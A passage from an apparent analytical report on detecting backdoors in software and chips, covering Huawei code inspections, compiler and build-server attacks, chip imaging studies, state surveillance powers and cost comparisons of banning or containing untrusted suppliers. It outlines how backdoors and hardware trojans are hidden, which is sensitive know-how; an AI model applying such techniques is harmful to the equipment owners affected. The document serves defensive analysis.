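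A sceptic can reply that ten years of inspection did not settle what the government wanted to know, which was whether Huawei's equipment was safe from the Chinese state. The NCSC's statement about state interference concerned only the defects that the centre had found. It did not rule out backdoors, and the centre was poorly placed to do so because, for most products, it could not show that it had the right code. A planted flaw would also be very hard to recognise among hundreds of accidental ones.

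Both views are right, because the centre was good at finding bad engineering but could never rule out a backdoor. The early reports are the hardest to defend, because the board gave full assurance in 2016 and 2017, before the centre had received all the code. By 2018 the inspectors had learned more about what they were missing, and the reports give no sign that Huawei's products had suddenly become worse. A buyer shown a clean inspection report should therefore ask whether the inspectors rebuilt the product and compared it with the installed version.

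The reports also cannot show that Huawei's code was worse than its competitors'. Britain had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so the public has no similar list of their flaws.

### How quickly an inspection goes out of date

The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, but Huawei issued large patches that changed much of a product's code. In 2019 four British telephone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line but offered no evidence, so the inspectors could not rely on work done in other countries.

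One telephone company installed a text-message system despite problems that the centre had found in it, expecting to upgrade once the centre had evaluated the next version. By the time of the 2018 report, it had still not upgraded.

Political decisions can also make an inspection obsolete. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, the company began replacing American components in its products. The centre expected to need more hardware experts to reach the same level of confidence, which could limit how many products it could examine.

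AI may make repeated reviews affordable. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that its model Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose source code anyone can read. Reviewers, most from independent security firms, checked 1,752 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, although some were less serious than the model had estimated. A tool like this could examine each new version as it arrives, but only if it had the right source code.

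### Why no test can clear every program

Even with complete and current code, inspectors face a mathematical limit, because no checker can correctly label every program "malicious" or "harmless". If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself. The program would send the owner's files to a stranger if the answer was "harmless" and do nothing if the answer was "malicious", so the checker would be wrong in both cases. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen made this argument about computer viruses in the 1980s.

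The argument rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for every possible program, but it does not make inspection hopeless. A checker that can answer "don't know" can avoid errors, and a buyer can refuse any product that gets this answer. People can also prove properties of a particular program, especially if its developers wrote it with such proofs in mind.

Two practical problems matter more to most buyers. One is that inspectors can't always tell whether a program is malicious, as the dispute over the Contec monitor's update routine showed.

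Testing a running device rarely finds a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a router opens a secret login when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A reviewer with the source code might notice the comparison with the secret number in an afternoon.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

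The source code may be clean even though the program is not. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a backdoor where no reviewer of source code would find it:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the translated version.
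2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever it translates a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to that version.
3. The attacker translates this altered compiler once, installs the result and deletes the changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but anyone who rebuilds the compiler must use the infected one, so the new compiler is infected too. If a supplier's compiler is infected, an inspector who rebuilds the product with it reproduces the backdoor exactly. A match between the rebuilt program and the shipped one therefore does not show that the product is free of backdoors.

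Attackers have used simpler versions of this idea. The Russian hackers who attacked SolarWinds put a program on the company's build server. It replaced one source file while the product was being compiled and then restored the original, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in 2021. SolarWinds' programmers could have reviewed their stored code every day without seeing the change.

Reproducible builds defend against this kind of attack. The developers remove dates, folder names and other accidental differences from the build process, so that anybody using the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare results. An attacker who controls one build server will be caught when its output differs from the others. Volunteers have made builds reproducible for most of the software in Debian, a widely used version of the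 Linux operating system.

Rebuilding a program to check the distributed copy can miss a backdoor if the rebuild starts from the wrong source code. In 2024, someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which makes a compression tool used in Linux, hid a backdoor in its official releases. A script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code repository that most reviewers would read. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should have.

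Reproducible builds also do not stop Thompson's attack if everybody uses the same infected compiler. David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, proposed a test for that in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T a different compiler from an independent source. T(s) means the program that T produces from s. The inspector carries out two steps:

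B = T(s)

C = B(s)

B will not look like A, because T translates code in its own way. But if T has no backdoor, B does exactly what the source code s describes. If A has no backdoor either, A and B are two translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. Since A was made by compiling s with a backdoor-free version of itself, C should be identical to A. If A contains a backdoor that is not in s, C will lack it and the two files will differ.

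T does not have to be a good compiler, or trustworthy in every respect, as long as it contains no trick that targets this particular source code. An attacker would have trouble planting such a trick in a compiler that the inspector picks without warning. When Wheeler applied the test, GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, passed, and a compiler infected in Thompson's way failed. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Some of Huawei's tools did not, so British inspectors could not have used the method on them.

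### Mathematical proof

Matching builds show that a program is a faithful translation of its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. Formal verification can establish more. Engineers describe the program and the machine it runs on mathematically, state a property the program should have, and write a proof that another program checks line by line. This suits a buyer who distrusts the supplier, because the buyer need not trust whoever wrote the proof as long as the checker accepts it.

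The obstacle has been the labor required. An earlier proof, for the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its AI model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs, some of which it had to fix before it could complete a proof.

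The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed data to these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ordinary testing can try only some of those inputs.

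Claude worked on compiled code, so a backdoor like Thompson's could not evade the proof just because it was missing from the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives a similar reason for proving properties of compiled programs for x86 chips, which most servers use. Such proofs don't require assuming that the compiler is free of bugs.

The proofs do not cover parts of the libraries that the test programs never reach, or programs that run several tasks at once. They apply to a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a chip design that many devices do not use. Most importantly for a buyer who fears backdoors, proving that a program never crashes does not rule out a secret password. The routine in the Contec monitor that overwrites the device's software could also pass such a proof.

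To rule out a secret password, someone would have to state and prove a property such as "nobody can log in without a password set by the owner". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Buyers should therefore check what was proved before relying on a claim that a product is "verified".

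Requiring suppliers to prove that their products contain no memory errors could make backdoors harder to hide. A saboteur could no longer disguise a backdoor as a memory error and would have to write it as explicit instructions, which a reviewer is more likely to recognise. But the proof would hold only if the chip carried out its instructions as described in the model used for the proof, and a hardware trojan could make the chip behave differently.

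## Inspecting chips for malicious changes

Inspectors have to compare a physical chip, which may contain billions of parts, with the drawing that the factory received. They cannot rebuild the chip from its design and compare two files, as they can with software.

### From design file to finished chip

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory. A custom chip typically goes through five stages:

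1. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, often adding ready-made blocks from other companies.
2. Software turns the description into a network of standard cells, small circuits that each perform one simple operation, and arranges them in a layout file.
3. The design company sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The foundry uses it to make masks, the stencils that project the pattern onto silicon.
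4. The foundry produces silicon wafers, each of which holds many copies of the chip.
5. The foundry or other plants package and test the chips, and somebody loads settings, keys or firmware into them.

A dishonest engineer, an infected design tool or a purchased circuit block can introduce a hardware trojan in the first two stages, and the layout file will then contain it. Someone who intercepts the file or can open it at the foundry can also change it before the masks are made. Once the masks are made, an attacker would have to alter the production process, swap chips or load malicious settings.

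Experts disagree about how much the foundry matters. A panel of 27 experts led by the US Air Force's chief scientist considered design, packaging, testing and configuration the riskiest stages, and modern mask and wafer production the least vulnerable, because an attacker could hardly change anything there unnoticed (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler attack, in which one person with access to the layout file swaps a few cells and the foundry then follows its normal procedures. The panel thought that leading foundries guard their customers' files too well for this to be the easiest route. This expert judgement is about the best plants, so a buyer whose chips come from an older or less careful one should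 not rely on it.

### Three kinds of test

| Test | What inspectors do | What they need | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Photograph the circuits and compare them with the layout file | The layout file, a laboratory and usually a chip they can destroy | Changes that look the same, and trojans that were already in the design |
| Electrical measurement | Record power use, timing or radio emissions while the chip works | Usually measurements from chips known to be clean | Small or inactive circuits |
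| Functional testing | Run programs and check the results | Knowledge of the correct results | Any trojan whose trigger does not occur during the test |

The most thorough inspection methods take days to weeks per chip, so laboratories use them only on small samples or on chips that already look suspicious. Most organisations rely on quick functional checks. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose power measurement as an intermediate step in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. They record how much power a small processor uses during a standard task, train a model on clean examples, and flag any chip that deviates from them. Laboratories could then reserve the slower methods for the flagged chips.

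Power measurements vary with temperature, age and small manufacturing differences, and a trojan that is waiting for its trigger may change the power draw by less than this normal variation. Comparing units of the same model, by power or any other measurement, also misses a trojan that the designer put in every chip.

### Thirty-seven of forty changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of imaging on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean smaller circuits, and the most advanced chips today are several generations beyond 28. The test was unusually open because the researchers published their photographs and software.

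Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the layout files and the finished chips. Because nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, Moos altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. He made ten small changes to each file so that it no longer matched the chip. Four made it look as if the foundry had added a cell, and six as if it had replaced one cell with another. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

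The team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer of circuits with an electron microscope, which took 23 to 53 hours per chip. Software then compared each cell with others that had the same label in the layout file. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough to check by hand.

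The result is encouraging, but the photographed areas measured only 1 to 2 square millimetres. At the speed the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a processor of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the largest on sale. Faster microscopes exist, and the researchers hoped that these, together with a cleaner laboratory and machine learning, would also catch the changes they had missed.

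### Cells that look alike and do the opposite

Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same photographs in March 2026 to find out whether better images would be enough. Their method compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To remove noise, they first combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell into a standard pattern. They then scored pairs of patterns:

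similarity = vias that line up ÷ all vias in the two cells

If 12 of 16 vias line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the two cells have the same pattern. In the original test, this method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed.

| Chip | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
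| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The many false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright spots in the photographs that the software mistook for vias.

Moos had chosen his replacements at random, but a skilled attacker would look for cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical patterns at 28 nanometres and one pair each at 90 and 40. At 65 nanometres the closest pairs scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs had opposite functions. For example, some inverters and buffers on the 28-nanometre chip look the same in the photographs, although an inverter swaps 1s and 0s and a buffer passes the signal on unchanged.

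Such a swap can give every program the privileges normally reserved for the operating system. The researchers showed this by replacing a handful of cells with their opposites in the layout of a small open-source processor, though they did not have the altered processor made. This trojan is always active, so a functional test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it even though the images look normal. A trojan activated only by a rare trigger could escape both image inspection and functional testing, but it would need many more replaced cells.

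Sharper photographs do not help distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. A technique that shows how the silicon was chemically treated could distinguish some of them, but it would be expensive to use on a whole chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells on newer generations of chips to be harder to tell apart, because cells at 28 nanometres resembled one another more than those on the older chips. This is plausible but not yet established, because they had only one 28-nanometre cell library (the set of cells that a foundry offers its customers).

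The proposed remedy is for designers to check a library once and avoid the cells that have a look-alike. At 28 nanometres this meant excluding nine types of cell, which made the test processor only 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but the design would no longer contain the ones they resemble, so a swap would show up in the images.

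Other attempts to protect layouts have been less successful. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to harden 7-nanometre layouts while three attackers looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### When the design is suspect or secret

Both imaging studies assume that the original design contains nothing malicious. Dorschel and colleagues also assume that the attacker only swaps cells from the foundry's library. A chip with a backdoor in its design would match its layout file, so imaging could not have settled the dispute over the hidden function in the ProASIC3.

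To find a trojan in the design, inspectors have to analyse the design itself. Formal verification works on chip designs as well as software, but it takes a lot of computation for large designs. Machine-learning detectors avoid this by searching the network of cells for suspicious patterns. Researchers usually test them on circuits with at most tens of thousands of cells, whereas a modern chip can have hundreds of millions.

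*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a more realistic test. Software automatically hid trojan-like patterns in large design files, the biggest with about 9.7 million connections, using parts of the circuit that are hard to activate and observe. Several leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The test was deliberately hard, because the software favoured hiding places predicted to defeat detectors, but a capable attacker would do the same. A buyer can therefore infer little about detection in a real processor from good results on small circuits.

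Buyers of standard commercial chips usually do not have the design files. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) offers a functional test for processors in this case. The researchers identify events that rarely happen inside an open-source processor, which an attacker might use to trigger a malicious change, and use a language model to write programs that cause them. Many of these events also occur in other processors that run the same instructions, so a buyer can run the programs on a chip whose internal design is secret.

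The researchers worked with 368 events and about 500 programs. They tried the programs on two other open-source processors, which they treated as black boxes, and covered more than 80% of the triggers based on the rarest 5% of events. The method may catch a smaller share of actual trojans, because a trojan may wait for several rare events in a particular order, and the tester has to notice what it does once a program activates it.

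### How many chips to inspect

Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer has to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose inspectors choose n chips at random from a large lot in which a fraction p is altered, and their method recognises every altered chip. Then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would need to sample 299 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Imaging the 28-nanometre chip in the Bochum study took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would take almost 15 months to image all 299.

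An imperfect method needs a larger sample. If it detects only half of the altered chips, inspectors have to examine 598 to have the same 95% chance. If it cannot detect the change at all, as when the original and altered cells look identical, no sample is large enough.

If every chip is altered, inspecting one is enough, provided the method can detect the change. A trojan in the layout file normally ends up in every chip made from it, so inspecting a few chips works well against tampering at that stage. It works badly against interdiction, because an attacker who replaces a single chip in a lot of 10,000 has a 97% chance of escaping an inspection of 299. Building a device with chips from several suppliers, so that no single chip can compromise it, may offer better protection than inspecting a larger sample.

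The inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves. If the supplier provides the sample, the calculation is worthless, because a dishonest supplier would send clean chips.

### Trusted foundries and the Pentagon's change of course

The US Department of Defense has mainly tried to control who makes its custom chips. Its rules require accredited suppliers for those used in critical systems. The best-known arrangement, the trusted foundry, uses commercial plants owned by the American company GlobalFoundries, with added security and government-cleared staff.

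This arrangement is better at keeping secrets than at preventing sabotage. Coleman's panel found that it relies on normal commercial practice to keep the chips free of malicious changes, without checking that it does. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not sabotaged production, but said this was "impossible to prove".

In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) gives the officials' reasons. The most advanced plants need specialists from around the world, which is hard to reconcile with the security rules, and commercial pressure left the trusted foundries with increasingly outdated technology. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*,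 the military had secure American production only down to 14 nanometres because GlobalFoundries had put its 7-nanometre process on hold. In 2023 the accreditation reached 12 nanometres, and there was no plan to go further. Most of the military's chips are standard commercial products, which the trusted foundry does not cover.

The Pentagon therefore began developing an approach it called quantifiable assurance. It replaces trust in cleared staff with the assumption that nothing is safe until someone has checked it. Each weapons programme lists the threats to a chip and chooses countermeasures, and outside experts then evaluate the plan. Much of the evidence comes from records modern factories already keep. An unexplained delay in one batch, for example, could mean somebody had time to tamper with it.

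A new military satellite navigation receiver became the test case because no accredited supplier could make its chip. Its designers left the secret military functions out of the chip and planned to load them after manufacture, so a commercial foundry would never see them. Getting access to the technology took more than two years. Licensing disputes then kept some third-party design blocks out of the files that government experts received, which limited how well they could rebuild and verify the design. British inspectors of Huawei's software had a similar problem when they received incomplete source code.

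Coleman's panel supported the new approach but objected to its name, because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified". Experts can judge the evidence but cannot reduce it to a reliable number. A trial with three chip designs uncovered vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed, but companies' reluctance to share confidential production data was a major obstacle. The panel recommended using both approaches, with cleared staff to protect secrets and production data to detect tampering.

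The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.50* (2025) requires risk-based assessments for decisions about chips. According to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity, programmes should use accredited suppliers whenever possible and otherwise rely on evidence or approved risk-based methods. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) still found gaps between the aims of the Pentagon's policies on trusted chips and what it has put into practice.

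## Choosing between a ban, a restriction and containment

A buyer who cannot prove that a product has no backdoor can still assess its supplier by considering whether the supplier's government can force it to help, whether that government would gain from doing so, and what the consequences of discovery would be. A buyer who is still worried can ban the product, restrict it or contain it. A restriction keeps the product out of the most sensitive places, such as the core of a telephone network. Containment means allowing the product but designing the rest of the system so that it can do little harm.

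### Who can give a supplier secret orders

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may demand this help, and anyone who obstructs them risks prosecution or up to fifteen days' detention. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (WITA) contrasts these duties with China's counterespionage law, which is much more defensive.

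The law requires agencies to respect human rights and allows a company to report officers who exceed their powers. But it does not require a judge to approve a demand in advance, and it mentions no right to refuse one. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from Chinese lawyers that no Chinese law lets the government order backdoors in telecommunications equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because Chinese law does not effectively constrain the government in its dealings with companies. It is safer for a foreign buyer to assume that Clarke is right, although the government's power to order a backdoor does not prove that it has done so.

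China's government can also benefit from flaws that nobody planted. Since September 2021 its rules have required makers to report a vulnerability in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Until the vulnerability is public, people who find it may not share it with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to China's civilian intelligence service. That service could therefore learn about an accidental flaw in a router before the router's owners have a patch. European Union rules also require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

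The best-known American power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. One directive, quoted in an opinion of the US surveillance court, FISC (2023), required a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance" needed. Judges approve the programme's rules each year but not the individual targets, and companies must keep their help secret. Companies can challenge a directive in court, and this one won because the judges found that the law did not cover its kind of service. Congress widened the law in 2024.

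Attempts at a temporary extension of Section 702 failed before it expired in June 2026, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* describes a debate over what a lapse would mean. Even after a lapse, judges could still order companies to help under older parts of the same act. American courts are a check on this power, but they mostly protect the company and people in the United States. A ministry in India whose email is stored by an American company would have no part in such a case and would probably never hear of it.

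### Britain's order to Apple

Britain can give orders about how a product works. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of its Investigatory Powers Act lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption the company itself applied, and it can cover what a foreign company does abroad. The minister must first consult the company, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the notice.

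Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company must comply and may not reveal that the notice exists. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews or extends it. If the company objects, it can ask the minister to review the notice. It does not have to comply during the review, but it may not make changes in that time that would reduce its ability to help with surveillance.

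The government gave Apple such a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting under which only the user's own devices hold the keys to backups and most other data. According to court papers, the order covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable". The Washington Post revealed the order in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the setting from Britain later that month.

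Privacy International, a campaign group that is itself suing the government, gives the later history in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that a second notice, limited to "British users", had replaced the first. Apple's original case ended that month. In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had returned to court to challenge the second notice.

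Officials refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the bare details of Apple's case need not stay secret (11KBW, 2025). The ICO, which regulates freedom of information, still upheld the government's refusal to confirm or deny in February 2026 (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal confirmed the notice on 19 November 2026. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the judges inferred the government had authorised press briefings about it, which undermined its case for secrecy.

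The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027, Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) points out that, for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to obtain keys that the feature was designed to keep from it.

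Apple withdrew the setting openly, so its British customers know that they no longer have the stronger protection. This makes the product weaker but does not create a backdoor. Apple would have created one if it had kept offering the setting while secretly retaining a key, and the law would have forbidden it to tell anyone about the notice.

China, the United States and Britain can all order companies to help them and to keep that help secret. The main difference is how a company can respond. Apple withdrew a product, sued, and persuaded three judges to reject the government's argument for secrecy, although this took almost two years. No Chinese company is publicly known to have fought an intelligence demand in court. Buyers also need to consider which government is likely to become their enemy. A British power company has more to fear from an order from Beijing than from one from Washington,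 while the reverse is true for an Iranian power company.

### The argument for exclusion

Schneier's *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (2019) describes the basic worry about Huawei, that the Chinese government could require the company to put backdoors in its 5G routers, then use them to eavesdrop or take control of the routers in a war. A full argument for excluding such a supplier needs six premises.

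1. The supplier's government can force it to help. American and British law also contain such powers, so a rule against every supplier under a law of this kind would leave almost nobody to buy from. The premise only separates one supplier from another if the buyer also considers the courts and the likely enemy.

2. That government would gain from using the product. Control of a country's telephone exchanges could matter a great deal in a war, while control of its office printers probably would not. Critics can also point out that Volt Typhoon needed no Chinese products, though that objection is weaker for sabotage than for spying.

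3. Inspection cannot rule out a hidden function. Few experts dispute this, but it is equally true of Cisco and Ericsson. Since inspections do not cover later updates, the premise also supports taking control of updates away from the supplier.

4. A clean commercial record says little about conduct in war. In peacetime, a company that would refuse a sabotage order and one that would obey it can both spend twenty years serving customers well, because nobody has given the order. War removes the commercial reason for good behaviour, and managers who refuse may go to prison. Defenders of the supplier reply that, on this reasoning, no good conduct could ever clear it. They are right about conduct, but a supplier can still give up some of its power, for instance by letting customers decide which updates their equipment accepts.

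5. Sabotage would cost much more than replacement. This is plausible for a national telephone network and doubtful for a town's buses, which could be back on the road in days if the fault were repairable. No state has yet shut down another country's network through a supplier in this way, so estimates of the damage are largely guesswork.

6. No cheaper measure would reduce the risk enough. Australian and British officials disagreed about this when they considered 5G. The Australians argued that 5G blurs the boundary between the sensitive core of a network and the radio masts at its edge, so a threat anywhere endangers the whole network. Britain's NCSC thought the two could be kept apart, and in January 2020 the government proposed to keep Huawei out of the core and limit its share of the edge. Britain gave up this compromise six months later, mainly because American export controls had made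 Huawei's future products harder to assess. Nobody had shown that the separation would fail.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, so the argument can succeed for a telephone exchange but fail for a bus from the same country. The last premise is usually the easiest to challenge because engineers have several ways to limit what an untrusted product can do.

### Containing a product that nobody trusts

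Sue Gordon, then a senior American intelligence official, said of 5G in 2019 that "you have to presume a dirty network". Schneier, who quotes her, compares building a secure network from untrusted parts to designing the internet, which is reliable although its parts are not. He warns that security is much harder to achieve than reliability and that current technology is not good enough. Parts that break by accident usually fail at different times, whereas every product from one supplier could be used against its owner at the same moment.

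| Method | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The device can reach only the few machines it needs | It can still do its own job badly, as when an inverter cuts the power |
| Blocked outbound traffic | A firewall drops every message to an address that the owner has not approved | A hidden radio avoids the firewall, and secrets can hide in permitted messages |
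| Local control of updates | The owner tests each update on a spare device, then installs it in stages | The harmful function may already be in the device, or may wait until the tests are over |
| Mixed suppliers | Two or more makers' products share the work | Each additional supplier is another possible spy |

A firewall that blocked outbound traffic would have stopped the Contec monitor from sending patient data to a university's IP address, whatever the reason the address was there. Oslo's bus operator, Ruter, had a harder problem because its Chinese buses communicate over the mobile network. But all of a bus's outside connections go through one point, so Ruter can cut them by removing the SIM card. After testing the buses, Ruter announced plans to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus.

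Delaying updates is also risky, because operators of the Volt Typhoon botnet search for newly published vulnerabilities within hours. An owner who tests every patch for a month leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for that long. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security patches quickly on equipment that outsiders can reach and to test updates for longer on equipment behind several layers of protection.

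Using more than one supplier helps protect against sabotage but can make spying easier. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 5% chance of being treacherous. The chance that both are treacherous, and can shut down the whole network together, is 0.25%. The chance that at least one is treacherous, which is enough for spying, is 9.75%, up from 5% with a single supplier. Two brands that buy the same chip or program are not independent and count as one supplier for this purpose.

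If several devices perform the same calculation, they can also vote on the answer. Outvoting N devices that give wrong answers takes 2N + 1 devices in total, so three are enough to outvote one. Voting does not catch a device that gives the right answers while copying them to somebody else.

### Spreading a key over several chips

For one valuable kind of secret, designers can prevent leaks without knowing which chip is dishonest. Encryption keys often sit inside a single security chip, where one hardware trojan could expose them. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, designed a device called Myst that never puts a whole key into any chip. It uses a group of k chips from separate supply chains, which create a key together:

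1. Each chip picks a secret random number xᵢ, its share of the key, and calculates Yᵢ = xᵢG. G is a public point on an elliptic curve, so Yᵢ does not give away xᵢ.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ, a short fingerprint that commits it to that value. A dishonest chip therefore cannot wait to see the other values and then choose its own to suit them.
3. The chips reveal their values and check them against the fingerprints. The sum of the Yᵢ is the public key, which anyone may know. The private key is the sum of the xᵢ, and no chip ever calculates it.

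To sign or decrypt something, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share. As long as one chip is honest and keeps its share secret, the others cannot reconstruct the key, even if they all work for the same spy agency. If each chip has a probability q of being compromised, independently of the rest, then:

chance that the key is safe = 1 − qᵏ

If each of three chips has a 10% risk of being compromised, the key has a 99.9% chance of being safe. Each additional chip cuts the remaining risk tenfold, while cost grows in proportion to the number of chips. Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype with 120 tamper-resistant chips and measured less than 1% computational overhead for signing and decryption.

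The 99.9% figure assumes that the chips are compromised independently. If one agency can reach all three factories, a third chip adds nothing. The design also relies on a trustworthy operator to select the chips and a trustworthy developer to write their software, so an infected program loaded into every chip would defeat it. When an operation needs every share, a single compromised chip can block it by not responding, so the operator needs spare groups of chips. The method is practical for small calculations with keys but would be far too cumbersome for a router that handles a city's traffic.

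### When each choice is cheapest

An illustrative calculation shows how the choice depends on the probability of sabotage. Suppose a power company is buying control equipment, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Sabotage during the life of the equipment would cost 3,000. A ban, which means buying elsewhere, costs an extra 60. Containment costs 15 and prevents 80% of the loss, so sabotage would still cost 600. If p is the chance of sabotage, the expected costs are:

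| Choice | Expected cost | If p is 0.5% | If p is 2% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the product | 3,000p | 15 | 60 | 300 |
| Contain it | 15 + 600p | 18 | 27 | 75 |
| Ban it | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Accepting the product is cheapest when the risk p is below 0.625%, the point at which 3,000p equals 15 + 600p. Containment is cheapest from there up to 7.5%, where 15 + 600p reaches 60. Above 7.5%, the company should choose a ban. Two advisers who put the risk at 1% and 7% should therefore both recommend containment, even though they disagree strongly about the supplier.

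The table understates the cost of a ban because it leaves out any risk from the replacement. If the new supplier carries a 1% risk of its own, a ban costs 60 + 30 = 90, and the upper threshold rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. Containing the replacement as well lowers the total to 60 + 15 + 6 = 81 and the threshold to 11%.

The choice also depends on how well containment works. If containment prevented only half of the loss, it would be the cheapest option only at probabilities between 1% and 3%. If it prevented less than a quarter, it would never be the cheapest. A buyer should therefore test containment, for example by disconnecting the supplier's servers and checking that the equipment still runs. A small chance of catastrophe can also have the same expected cost as a certain small loss, so a government that could not recover from the catastrophe may reasonably choose a ban at a lower probability.

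### What replacement costs

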